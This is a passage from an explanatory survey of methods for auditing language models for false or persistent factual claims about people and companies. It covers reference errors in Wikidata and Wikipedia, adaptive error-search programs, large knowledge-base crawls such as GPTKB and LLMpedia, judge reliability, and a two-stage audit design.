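The knowledge base can itself be a source of error. Wikidata deliberately lets editors record facts that contradict each other. According to *Survey on English Entity Linking on Wikidata* (2021), ranks and dates help to show which statement applies. For example, someone who has married twice has two spouses in Wikidata, and the right answer depends on the date. An auditor should also leave out statements that editors have marked as deprecated, a label that *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) uses as a sign of low quality.

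Missing dates cause subtler mistakes. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) made dated test questions from Wikidata and treated a fact without a start date as true from the beginning of the period studied. The researchers warn that such gaps can produce wrong questions. If Wikidata gives no start date for a company's current owner, a model that correctly names the previous owner for an earlier year will be marked wrong. *StaleBench* (2026) applied a stricter rule to the same collection, keeping only facts with a single value in every year. Of 5,839 facts, 892 met this rule and had also changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. An auditor could use the single-value rule without requiring that a fact had changed.

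Wikipedia also contains contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which a program checked 700 randomly chosen facts from the English edition against the rest of the encyclopedia. The program flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3 per cent of the sample. The true share may be higher, because the program can miss contradictions. A contradiction shows that at least one of the two statements is wrong, but not which.

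Even if only a few per cent of a reference's entries are wrong, they can account for a large share of a model's apparent errors. Suppose 3 per cent of the entries are wrong, and a model gives the true answer 80 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 questions, the model will contradict about 194 correct entries by being wrong and about 24 faulty entries by being right. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time, it will contradict about 19 correct entries and 29 faulty ones, so most of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the reference.

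The next risk is a badly written question. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluHunter, a program that tests models against Wikidata. The researchers first asked ChatGPT to turn triples into questions, but 26 of 200 questions didn't match what they wanted. Fixed grammatical rules preserved the intended meaning in 98.5 per cent of cases, so the researchers used the rules to write the questions and ChatGPT only to polish the wording.

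Some well-written questions have several right answers. HalluHunter therefore asks an open question only when the subject has exactly one entry for the relation. It can ask for the capital of China, but not for "the city of China". The rule works only if Wikidata is complete. If two people founded a firm and Wikidata lists only one of them, HalluHunter still asks who founded it and marks a model wrong for naming the other founder.

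HalluHunter counts a refusal as an error because it measures what models can recall, but an auditor looking for false claims should count refusals separately.

Finally, the program has to recognise a right answer under another name, such as "Great Britain" for "United Kingdom". *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* compares five ways of doing this on 500 answers, 238 of which annotators had judged wrong. It uses a method that turns the model's answer and the expected answer into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then measures how close the lists are. This caught 98 per cent of the wrong answers, but about 22 per cent of the answers it flagged were acceptable. Asking ChatGPT whether the two answers matched flagged no acceptable answers, but missed about a third of the wrong ones. Comparing meanings therefore suits a search whose results people will check, while asking ChatGPT is safer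 if nobody will. *StaleBench* takes alternative names from Wikidata's aliases and Wikipedia's redirects, which an auditor could also use for matching.

Comparing an answer with only the current entry doesn't show whether a false claim is outdated or invented. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) instead used Wikidata's full dated list of who had held each position. The questions covered heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners. Asked who was coaching the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, a Llama 2 model named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named Bilić, who wasn't on the list.

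Outdated answers and answers that were never true can both be persistent. Measures of the model's uncertainty, including semantic entropy, were little better than guessing at detecting whether a fact had changed since training, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57. An auditor therefore needs to know when each fact was true to tell, for example, whether a model is naming a company's chief executive from last year or someone who never had the job.

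### Stochastic error ascent

Even one passage from each of Wikipedia's 7.1 million documents would take 177.5 million questions to test, at 25 questions a passage. Stochastic error ascent, a search method from 2025, tries to find as many errors as possible with far fewer. Suppose *e*(*x*) is the share of questions about passage *x* that a model answers wrongly, *c*(*x*) is the cost of asking them, and *B* is the budget. In simplified form, the aim is to choose the set of passages *S* that gives the largest

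sum of *e*(*x*) over all *x* in *S*, while the sum of *c*(*x*) over *S* is at most *B*.

Nobody knows *e*(*x*) before testing the passage, so the program has to guess where errors are likely. It works in rounds:

1. The program takes a batch of passages and generates multiple-choice questions from them, some of which it rephrases.
2. The model under test answers 25 questions for each passage.
3. A passage on which the model gets at least half the questions wrong, meaning 13 or more, becomes a lead.
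4. The program retrieves passages similar in meaning to the leads and tests those next.
5. A graph records which passage led to which. If a lead keeps bringing up passages that produce few errors, the program drops it.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out. If a model did badly on a passage about one maker of tide gauges, the program would probably test it on passages about other instrument makers next. The program needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

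The method assumes that errors cluster, and a study of unsafe answers gives this some independent support. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) took prompts that had produced five safe answers in a row, ranked them by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, and tested the top tenth more heavily. This found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as choosing prompts at random for one model, and 1.7 times as many for another. Factual errors may cluster more or less strongly than unsafe answers.

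*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) has one language model propose topics and write questions from the relevant Wikipedia articles. The program then measures how well another model does on each topic and uses the scores to propose harder ones. A run has eight rounds of five topics and costs about $15. Stochastic error ascent, a later method, had an average error rate of 0.38 in its developers' tests, compared with 0.30 for AutoBencher.

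The two programs have different aims, though. AutoBencher keeps only topics whose Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views, such as Fordism and the Permian extinction. It also favours questions that separate strong models from weak ones and change the models' usual ranking. A search that covers 7.1 million documents can more easily reach obscure subjects, on which models tend to do worse. If the comparison kept AutoBencher's popularity rule, some of the difference comes from the choice of subjects rather than a better search method.

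The developers also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, but this comparison is even less equal. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, wanted to map what a model can and can't do. Their program has a model invent tasks that differ from earlier ones, without consulting any reference work. In 5,000 attempts with GPT-4o, it produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including logic puzzles, creative writing and legal interpretation. In one failure it found, GPT-4o reversed the words of a sentence but didn't replace "dog" with "cat". Because the program looks for variety and counts successes as discoveries too, it will naturally find few factual errors. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how well stochastic error ascent would do against another search for false facts.

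In a human check, all 1,000 questions generated by stochastic error ascent passed. If those questions were a random sample, fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the rest would fail the same check. But the check only compared each answer with its source passage, so if Wikipedia names the wrong founder of a company, a question based on that passage can pass and still cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. When Li and colleagues paid people to check AutoBencher's questions, about 5 per cent had wrong answers overall, including 6.7 per cent in history and 7.2 per cent in science. The two checks may have used different standards, so the difference in error rates doesn't show that one program writes better questions.

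The most important limitation for this subject is that the 0.5 threshold applies to a whole passage, and the 25 questions about it may concern many different facts. A model could get 13 of them wrong without repeating the same false claim. With four options per question, a model that picked at random would get about 19 wrong, well above the threshold. Rephrasing doesn't solve this, because the passage's score combines all the answers. To find persistent false claims, an auditor would have to check whether the model repeats each wrong answer.

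The program searches where it expects to find errors, so the error rate of 0.38 mostly reflects how well it chose where to look. It does not mean that the model is wrong about 38 per cent of what Wikipedia contains. Estimating how common errors are requires a random sample.

### HalluHunter

HalluHunter also looks for weak spots, but among triples instead of passages. It can turn the hidden fact into a yes-or-no, multiple-choice or open question. For multiple choice, it takes the three wrong options from other triples with the same relation. A question about Donald Trump's children might offer Ivanka Trump alongside the daughters of Barack Obama, Bill Clinton and Bill Gates. It can also join triples into a chain, as in "Where was Michelle Obama's spouse educated?"

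The program begins with random triples. In every later round, it generates a new question for each one from the round before. One time in five, it picks a relation on which the model has been right less than 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise, if the model answered the earlier question wrongly, the new one concerns one of the ten entities most similar to the one it got wrong, judged by their places in Wikidata's network of facts. If the model answered correctly, the program picks another triple at random.

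Wang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, without web search. Each round had 1,000 questions per type in each of three fields. Median accuracy fell between the random round and the fifth adaptive round, from 71 to 46 per cent in the humanities, from 70 to 38 per cent in social science, and from 65 to 37 per cent in science and mathematics. The search clearly finds harder questions. The paper's best-known figure, errors on up to 55 per cent of questions, seems to be an average over several rounds or fields, since the median error rate in science and mathematics had reached 63 per cent by the fifth adaptive round.

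Harder questions aren't necessarily more useful for finding false claims about people. GPT-4o's weakest relations included the "mass excess" and "binding energy" of atomic nuclei, which it got right about a quarter of the time, but nobody's reputation depends on these values. The topics included history and philosophy, which involve many famous people, but companies weren't among them. An auditor could restrict the program to people and companies, although these experiments don't show how much the adaptive rounds would help there.

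HalluHunter can't currently establish whether an error is persistent, because it removes each triple from the pool after using it. This avoids repeating questions about facts it has already tested, but it means the program never checks whether the model repeats a wrong answer. Some of the errors it finds are probably persistent and others random, but the published results don't show which are which.

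The researchers checked whether the search stays within one small part of Wikidata by measuring how many other entities were directly linked to the ones it had visited. After 5,000 questions, the average was 0.47 for the adaptive search and 0.41 for random questions, although random questions did slightly better in social science. These figures suggest that the search is varied, but they don't measure the share of all errors found, because a search can pass close to an entity without asking about the fact that the model gets wrong.

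A newer program handles the choice between familiar weaknesses and unexplored areas more explicitly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, arrange test questions in a tree, in which each question can lead to variations on the same topic or to new topics. To decide which branch to extend, the program gives each one a score:

score = failure rate + β × √(ln *N* / *n*).

*N* is the number of times the program has extended the parent question, *n* is the number of times it has extended this branch, and β sets how much the score favours branches that have been tried less. Suppose β is 0.5 and *N* is 12. A branch with six failures in ten tries scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, while one with one failure in two tries scores 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06. The program tries the second branch next, despite its lower failure rate, because two tries are too few to judge it.

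ProbeLLM looks for types of mistake that recur across related questions, so the recurring failures it finds are not necessarily repeats of the same false claim. Huang, Jiang and colleagues warn that ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers can be mistaken for model failures. ProbeLLM uses web searches and code to check its reference answers before it counts a failure. Checking matters more in an adaptive search than in a random one, because a faulty question can lead the program to search for more like it.

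### A two-stage audit of people and companies

An audit can skip most of its questions without following errors from one topic to the next. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 people and companies at random from Wikidata and chooses five facts about each. For people, these might be date of birth, birthplace, university, employer and current office. For companies, they might be founder, founding year, headquarters, chief executive and owner. Questions about facts that change should name a date, and the reference should include every known founder or employer.

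In the first stage, the model answers one question about each fact, which takes 50,000 calls. A program compares the answers with the reference and sets aside refusals. Only facts whose answers contradict the reference go to the second stage, where the model answers the same question 20 more times in fresh conversations. If 20 per cent of the first answers contradict the reference, the second stage covers 10,000 facts and takes 200,000 calls. The whole audit then takes 250,000 calls, compared with a million if every fact were tested 20 times.

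For any share *c* of contradicted answers, the total is 50,000 × (1 + 20*c*).

| First answers contradicted | Follow-up calls | Total calls | Compared with testing everything 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 150,000 | 15% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 250,000 | 25% |
| 40% | 400,000 | 450,000 | 45% |

The AA-Omniscience results showed that the share of wrong answers differs widely between models, so an auditor should run a small trial before setting a budget.

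Calls can be cheap. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* reports that testing nine models cost about $400. The single-step questions alone came to 54,000 per model, so the average call cost less than a tenth of a cent. At that price, staging would reduce the bill from roughly $800 to $200. The saving matters more with models that reason at length before answering, since at two cents a call it would be $15,000.

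The auditor could spread the 20 follow-up answers over ten wordings, two for each, including one wording that lets the model decline. A claim might count as persistent if the same false answer appears at least 16 times, and so under at least eight wordings. The first answer shouldn't count towards the 16, because it is the reason the claim is on the list.

Asking about each fact only once will miss some persistent false claims. If a model names Daniel Whitcombe nine times out of ten, the first stage has a one-in-ten chance of missing that claim. Asking about every fact twice would reduce the chance to one in a hundred, but would add 50,000 calls, plus follow-ups for any new contradictions.

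The first stage misses rare errors far more often than persistent ones. In the experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater, 16.0 per cent of the prompts that had produced five safe answers from a Qwen model produced at least one unsafe answer in a separate run of 150 answers. For a Gemma model, the figure was 3.8 per cent. Such misses would be alarming in a search for dangerous instructions, where one failure can be enough to cause harm, but they matter less here because a false claim that appears once in 100 answers isn't persistent. To measure what the first stage misses, the auditor can draw 500 of the matching facts at random and ask about each another 20 times, which takes only 10,000 extra calls.

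The second stage also raises the share of contradictions that are caused by faults in the reference. True answers tend to recur, so a model that correctly contradicts a faulty entry will usually do so again. Suppose 1,200 of the 10,000 contradicted answers are true and 8,800 are false. If 90 per cent of the true answers recur but only 30 per cent of the false ones do, the final list will contain 1,080 true answers and 2,640 false ones, and the share of true answers will have risen from 12 to 29 per cent. A person therefore has to check each claim on the list against a better source, such as a company register, before anyone calls it false. It makes sense to do this last, because a person's time costs much more than 20 calls to a model.

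This design can find a wrong founder, birthplace or owner, but only for entities that Wikidata includes. It would also miss most of the accusations that people have taken to court. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint concerned murders that never happened, so no triple in a knowledge base would have led a program to generate a question about them. Finding such claims requires starting from the model's output about a person and then looking for evidence.

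## Crawling what a model says about the world

A program can look for false claims without a prepared list of questions. It asks a model to list all the facts it can about one entity, then does the same for each new entity named in the answer, and repeats. Researchers call this *crawling*, a term also used for mapping the web by following links.

A crawl might reach Corvane Instruments through a harbour that uses its tide gauges. The model might then return ten triples about the company, including (Corvane Instruments, founded by, Daniel Whitcombe). The crawl would add Whitcombe's name to its queue, and the model might then supply a birthplace and a university for him. The crawl can collect these claims even if nobody suspected that the model was unreliable about the founder and Corvane has no entry in Wikidata.

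In *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Geva and colleagues crawled GPT-3 and collected about 70 triples per starting entity. Later crawls have collected more than a million times as many.

### What a question list leaves out

A fixed list of questions tests only what its designers thought to ask. As *Epistemic Twins* (2026) puts it, "one must know what to look for to find it". Researchers who build crawls call this *availability bias*, borrowing the term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied how people judge frequency by the examples that come easily to mind. A crawl can turn up errors nobody thought to ask about, such as a false marriage, a false award or a person who doesn't exist.

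A crawl will probably miss most private individuals, because it reaches a person or organisation only if the model names them in an answer about something else. Arve Hjalmar Holmen found ChatGPT's false murder story about him by typing in his own name. A crawl would have found it only if another answer had led to him.

An auditor can get round this by supplying the names and keeping the open request. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) did this with entities drawn at random from Wikipedia, and compared 20 models' answers with Wikipedia and other web pages. No model's answers included more than 35 per cent of the facts in those sources. GPT-5 Nano was cautious. Evidence supported 83 per cent of its triples, but its answers included only 9 per cent of the reference facts. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 39 and 35 per cent. A request for "all facts" therefore produces only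 a selection, which may omit a false claim that the model would make if asked directly.

### GPTKB

The first very large crawl was GPTKB, which Hu and colleagues built from GPT-4o-mini. It worked in four steps:

1. The program gave the model a name and asked for all the facts it knew, as triples. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 triples for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. If the model didn't know the subject, it was to return an empty list.
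2. The model sorted the objects of those triples into named entities and everything else, such as dates and phrases.
3. Each new entity joined the queue, and the program repeated the request for it.
4. After the crawl, the program merged relations that meant the same thing, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and removed some duplicate people.

The crawl began with Vannevar Bush. It reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three, and the researchers stopped it at the tenth level. The program queried the model about 5.8 million names, and the model returned facts for 2.9 million of them, including 281,000 people and 56,000 companies. The crawl produced 101 million triples. It took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

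The prompt seems to have influenced how many triples the model gave for each entity. It mentions the numbers ten and fifty, and about 860,000 entities have ten triples and 66,000 have fifty. A model that knows six facts about a small company may invent four more to reach ten.

Some of the entities are invented. A judge model checked a sample of 1,000 entities against web search results and classed 74 per cent as verifiable, 9 per cent as plausible and 17 per cent as unverifiable. Fictional characters were a particular problem because the crawled model kept generating numbered variants, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and then "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". A statement about a character nobody ever created can't be a persistent false claim, since it concerns no identified entity. But the model can also invent relatives for real people. GPTKB's entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham is mostly correct,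 but the wife it names is made up.

GPTKB also records many relationships in only one direction. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, yet only 8,000 of its 318,000 spouse triples have a matching triple in the other direction. Similarly, only 6,000 of the 61,000 triples that name a parent company have a counterpart that lists the subsidiary. A missing triple isn't a contradiction, since the model may have left it out, but an auditor can follow it up by asking the model who B is married to and checking whether it names someone other than A.

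### How many of the triples are false

Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 triples by searching the web for each one's subject and object and giving the top five snippets to Llama 3.1 70B to judge. The model labelled 31 per cent of the triples true, 61 per cent plausible, 1 per cent implausible and 7 per cent false.

Seven per cent of 101 million is about 7.1 million false triples. For a random sample of 1,000, the 95 per cent margin is

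1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The false share would then lie between 5.4 and 8.6 per cent, which is 5.5 to 8.7 million triples. The published percentages are weighted averages over the levels of the crawl, so the exact margin may differ somewhat.

This margin covers only sampling error, not the judge's mistakes or any falsehoods among the 62 million triples in the "plausible" group. If one in ten of those is false, the total almost doubles. The searches may also have missed some contradictions. A search for "Corvane Instruments Daniel Whitcombe" favours pages that mention Whitcombe, and could easily miss the page that names Marta Oduya.

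The 7.1 million figure is also an estimate. The crawl recorded every triple, but the judge checked only 1,000, so only about 70 false ones have been identified. Most of the work of an audit would go into checking claims rather than collecting them.

### A million encyclopedia articles

People usually read a model's answers as prose, so *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory, with links to other subjects. Each linked subject that passed a filter got its own article. The crawl started from Vannevar Bush and produced 1,008,947 articles.

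The researchers drew 1,000 articles at random. A judge model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each and compared them with two tiers of evidence. The first tier is the subject's Wikipedia article. The second is up to three web pages outside Wikipedia, from sources that meet a minimum quality score. The researchers scored 133 sites individually, including encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies, but any other .org site qualifies by default. The program searched only for the subject's name, so a false claim in the article couldn't influence which evidence it found.

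The judge labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", which correspond to supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims. "Supported" means the claim appears in the evidence or follows directly from it. "Refuted" means the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, such as a different founding year. "Insufficient" covers everything else, including every claim about a matter the evidence doesn't mention.

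| Subjects in the sample | Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 567 with a Wikipedia article | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| 779 with usable web pages | Web | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| 311 with web pages but no Wikipedia article | Web | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The share of claims that couldn't be verified against Wikipedia rose from 4 per cent one step from Bush, the starting point, to 43 per cent six steps away. The contradicted share never exceeded 2 per cent. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model isn't making more false statements about obscure subjects, and that there is less evidence to check its claims against. That is a fair reading of the claims the judge could settle, but it is less convincing for the others, because a short Wikipedia article can't contradict a statement about something it never mentions.

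The 1.2 per cent rests on few cases, at most about 68 contradicted claims out of 5,670 (ten from each of 567 articles). The rate may also depend on the set-up. In an earlier trial with the same writing model, settings and judge, 4.5 per cent of claims across 500 articles were contradicted, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

In a separate comparison covering 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited subjects, Wikipedia contradicted 0.8 per cent of LLMpedia's claims and 1.8 per cent of those in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia published by Elon Musk's company xAI. Publication makes an error persist even if the model made it only once, because every reader of the page sees it until someone changes the text.

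### Checking the judge

A search for false claims depends mainly on the "refuted" label, which was the judge's least reliable. Saeed and Razniewski had one person review 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label. The reviewer agreed with 94 per cent of the "insufficient" verdicts, 88 per cent of the "supported" ones and 82 per cent of the "refuted" ones.

The last figure means the reviewer confirmed 27 of the 33 contradictions. But the paper also reports that the reviewer found only 24 contradicted claims among all 99, and the two numbers can't both be right. If 27 is correct, 18 per cent of the reported contradictions were wrong. If 24 is correct, at least 27 per cent were. In a smaller check against web evidence, the reviewer confirmed seven out of ten. An auditor who published the judge's list unchecked would therefore report many errors the model hadn't made.

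The judge can also miss contradictions, and the check provides little evidence of how often it does. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, but they had chosen equal numbers of each label. In the crawl, "insufficient" verdicts are about 25 times as common as "refuted" ones, so a small error rate among them would have a large effect. Even if the reviewer found no contradictions among the 33 "insufficient" verdicts, the true rate there could be as high as 8.7 per cent. Applied to the 30.5 per cent of claims with that label, this would add 2.7 percentage points to the contradicted share, more than tripling it. Ruling this out would require reviewing several hundred "insufficient" verdicts.

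Other judges have similar limits. For *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski compared seven models as judges and chose Google's Gemma 4 26B, which matched human labels most often, 83 per cent of the time.

### GPTKB 1.5 and the wrong answers it contains

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The new crawl took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples describing 6.1 million entities. About 1.2 million of these entities are people.

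Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined the result. Their judge labelled 19.3 per cent of triples about people false, and 20.0 per cent of those about organisations. They also collected 50 triples that they could not verify as correct and looked for the cause:

- In 32, a real subject had the wrong object, usually something related. One triple made William McKinley the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, although he had represented the 17th.
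- In nine, the subject didn't exist, was ambiguous or was too obscure to check.
- In nine, the relation made no sense, probably because the program had merged relations that didn't belong together.

The last group, nearly a fifth of these apparent errors, probably came from the software that tidied the answers, so auditors could attribute claims to the model that it never made.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 again about 100 people it had named as someone's spouse but whose own entries didn't name that partner. It returned the expected partner in 9 cases, nothing in 13 and a wrong answer in 78. Some of the original marriages may also have been false, but the model still contradicted itself about who was married to whom. This is some of the most direct evidence from the crawls of false claims about people.

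A website that shows different models' triples side by side for 100 selected entities offers another kind of lead. For the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, both a GPT model and a Llama model gave a birth date that differs from Wikipedia's. Hu and colleagues don't say whether the two wrong dates match. If they do, a shared source is a likely explanation.

### Separating namesakes

Both early versions of GPTKB identify an entity by its name alone. A notary and a dentist both called Anna Keller would share one entry, so the dentist's lost licence would appear to be a fact about the notary. LLMpedia has the same weakness when two subjects have exactly the same name.

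*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a remedy used to build GPTKB 2.0. Every entity has a number and a one-sentence description as well as a name. Suppose the knowledge base already contains Munich, the capital of Bavaria, and the model then lists "Munich", meaning the film, among the actor Mathieu Amalric's notable works. The program gives a model this triple and the five existing entities with the most similar names, and has it decide whether any of them is meant. None is, so the model writes a description of the film. The program then compares this description with those of other entities called Munich, in case the first search missed the right one. If there is still no match, the film gets its own number. Later requests for facts include the description to specify which Munich is meant.

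GPT-5.1 supplied the facts, and the smaller GPT-5-mini made most of the decisions about whether entities were the same. The crawl took 70 days, cost $6,992 and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. Of these entities, 131,990 share a name with at least one other, including 309 called "Faculty of Law". When the researchers identified entities by name alone, the knowledge base listed 365 members of the eurozone. The new method reduced this to 30, still more than the actual 21.

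The researchers checked 100 cases of each of four kinds of decision. When the program treated two mentions with the same name as one entity, it made two mistakes. One was to combine Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a duke of Urbino, with a Holy Roman Empress of the same name who lived a century later. The program made no mistakes when it kept two entities with the same name apart, and nine when it merged different names. For five of 100 entities, it had failed to merge a duplicate.

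Two wrong merges in 100 are few, but they would matter in an audit because mixing up two people can produce the kind of accusation that ends in court. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a website that shows which candidates the program considered for each entity and what it decided. An auditor can use this to check whether the model or the program confused two people.

The descriptions can turn later prompts into leading questions. If Whitcombe enters the crawl through a false triple about Corvane, the model may describe him as the founder of Corvane Instruments. The prompt discourages repeating the triple but allows it where it seems essential. The program would then ask for facts about "Daniel Whitcombe, founder of Corvane Instruments", and any further triples linking him to the company would be poor evidence that the model makes the claim unprompted.

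### Why the three versions are hard to compare

Much of the variation between models in the published rates of false claims comes from the judges. The published rate is nearly three times as high for GPT-4.1 as for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and close to zero for GPT-5.1.

| Crawl | Who or what judged the triples | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | Llama 3.1, fixed web search | 31% | 61% | 7% |
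| GPTKB 1.5 | Automatic judge, fixed web search | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 1.5 | Manual check of 100 triples | 75% | – | 14% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | Manual check of 200 triples | 94.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | AI agent, with entity description | 92.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | AI agent, without description | 80.0% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | Llama 4 Scout, fixed web search | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
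| GPTKB 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7, own web searches | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, own web searches | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

(The remaining triples were implausible or undecidable.)

The "plausible" share fell from 61 per cent in GPTKB to 5 per cent in version 1.5. Among triples labelled true or false, the false share was similar, at 18 per cent for GPTKB and 21 per cent for version 1.5. For GPTKB 2.0, the false share ranged from 1.4 to 19.9 per cent depending on the judge and how it searched. The three judges agreed fairly closely on how much was true, and differed mainly over whether a triple without clear support was plausible or false.

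The descriptions also made a large difference. They help a judge identify the entity a triple is about, but GPT-5.1 wrote them, so a mistaken description could lead the judge to accept a false triple. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The manual checks are the best guide, and they suggest real progress from version 1.5 to 2.0, but they are small. Two per cent of 200 is four triples, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 to 5 per cent, or between 0.2 and 1.9 million false triples in the whole of GPTKB 2.0. Some of the errors are also matters of opinion. One published example is the claim that John Hicks's book *The Theory of Wages* has unemployment as its main subject. When two of the researchers labelled the same 100 triples, they agreed on 90.

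### One answer per entity

All these crawls record a single answer for each entity, so they can't distinguish persistent false claims from random errors. The model might name the false wife listed in GPTKB every time it is asked about Jorge Cham, or it might have named her only once.

Hu and colleagues tested repetition on one entity, asking the model for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It returned about 21 triples per run in 52 runs and about 38 per run in 32. Ten runs failed, and the paper doesn't account for the other six. The 52 shorter answers contained 79 different triples, and any two of these answers overlapped by 0.67 on average. If that is the share of one answer's triples that also appear in another, the figures would fit about 14 triples appearing in nearly every answer and 65 appearing in about six answers each. Only identically worded triples counted as matches, so the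 answers agreed more in meaning than the overlap figure shows.

This shows that a single answer, even about a well-documented man, mixes stable claims with ones that don't recur. It doesn't show how many of the stable claims were false. For example, the paper doesn't report how often the model repeated the wrong number of children.

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) crawled GPT-4.1-mini on three subjects, running each crawl ten times at temperature 0.

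| Subject | Average triples per run | Different triples in ten runs | In at least two runs | In all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 11,671 | 53,320 | 20,859 | 1,160 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* (television series) | 1,137 | 4,631 | 1,925 | 171 |
| DAX 40 (German share index) | 1,656 | 5,999 | 2,976 | 302 |

Only 2 to 5 per cent of the distinct triples appeared in every run. Raising the temperature to 1 or starting from another entity barely changed how closely the Babylon crawls matched. Obscure entities recurred less often. The overlap between Babylon runs was 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata, compared with 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements.

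These results don't show that 95 per cent or more of the claims were random, because some triples differed only in wording and others were missing because the program never asked about the entity. Of 20 entities that appeared in the first Babylon run but not the second, ten were missing because the second run hadn't reached the entity that led to them, and five were there under a slightly different name. The "Celestial Bull" appeared in only two of the ten runs, but the model returned the same seven triples both times, so its answer may have been stable even though the crawl usually didn't ask about the entity.

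Some crawls had to be stopped before they finished. Llama 4 Scout's crawl about Babylon had reached 440,000 entities after 96 hours and was still producing more, while GPT-4.1-mini's produced about 1,700. Many of Scout's entities were invented, and some had made-up Wikidata numbers. Crawls in Italian, German and French also had to be stopped, partly because the model kept generating new names for the same things. The number of false triples in such a crawl reflects this runaway generation more than the model's usual errors.

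To make their final knowledge bases more stable, Giordano and Razniewski kept only triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. Like other consistency checks, this removes many random errors but keeps the persistent ones. They didn't check whether the triples were true, or test what happens when the prompt is reworded.

### From a crawl to persistent claims

Repeated crawls would show which false claims return, but inefficiently. Ten crawls like GPTKB 1.5 would cost about $141,000, and many claims would still be missing from some crawls because the program took a different route. It is better to crawl once, keep the list of entities, and ask the model about the same ones again.

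Comparing models also requires a fixed list of subjects. When Saeed and Razniewski let GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 each choose 120,000 subjects from the same starting point, only 20,417 appeared in all three collections. A false claim may be missing from one model's crawl only because that model never wrote about the subject.

The two-stage audit can also start from a finished crawl. A judge checks the triples about people and companies, and those it labels false go on to the second stage. Finding 1,000 false triples would take about 14,000 checks if 7 per cent were judged false, as in GPTKB, or about 83,000 at LLMpedia's rate of 1.2 per cent. The second stage would then take 20,000 calls, with 20 follow-up answers for each triple. Unverifiable claims need a different approach, particularly those about people whom no reference work covers.

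The follow-up should include both direct questions and the original open-ended request for facts. The model might name Whitcombe as the founder whenever it lists ten facts about Corvane, yet decline to answer when asked who founded the company. That claim would fail a strict test of persistence across wordings, but it would still mislead customers who asked a chatbot for a company profile.

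## Checking claims about people whom reference works omit

Suppose a language model keeps claiming that the notary Anna Keller lost her licence in 2015. She knows at once that this is false. It happened to a dentist of the same name. A program that looks for the notary in Wikipedia and Wikidata finds no entry, so it labels the claim unverifiable. An audit that counts only contradicted claims will leave this one out.

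A wider web search can give a worse result. If the only pages it finds about an Anna Keller are news stories about the dentist, a judge model that matches names alone will label the claim "supported". The auditor needs evidence about the right Anna Keller, and the most obvious source is Keller herself.

### Asking the person

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested language models on his own life. He is a software researcher who doesn't consider himself a public figure. He prompted each model once with "biography of Martin Monperrus", at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and counted the false statements in the answer. The abstract mentions 29 models, but the full table lists 33. Of those 33, 13 made no false statements and seven made at least seven each.

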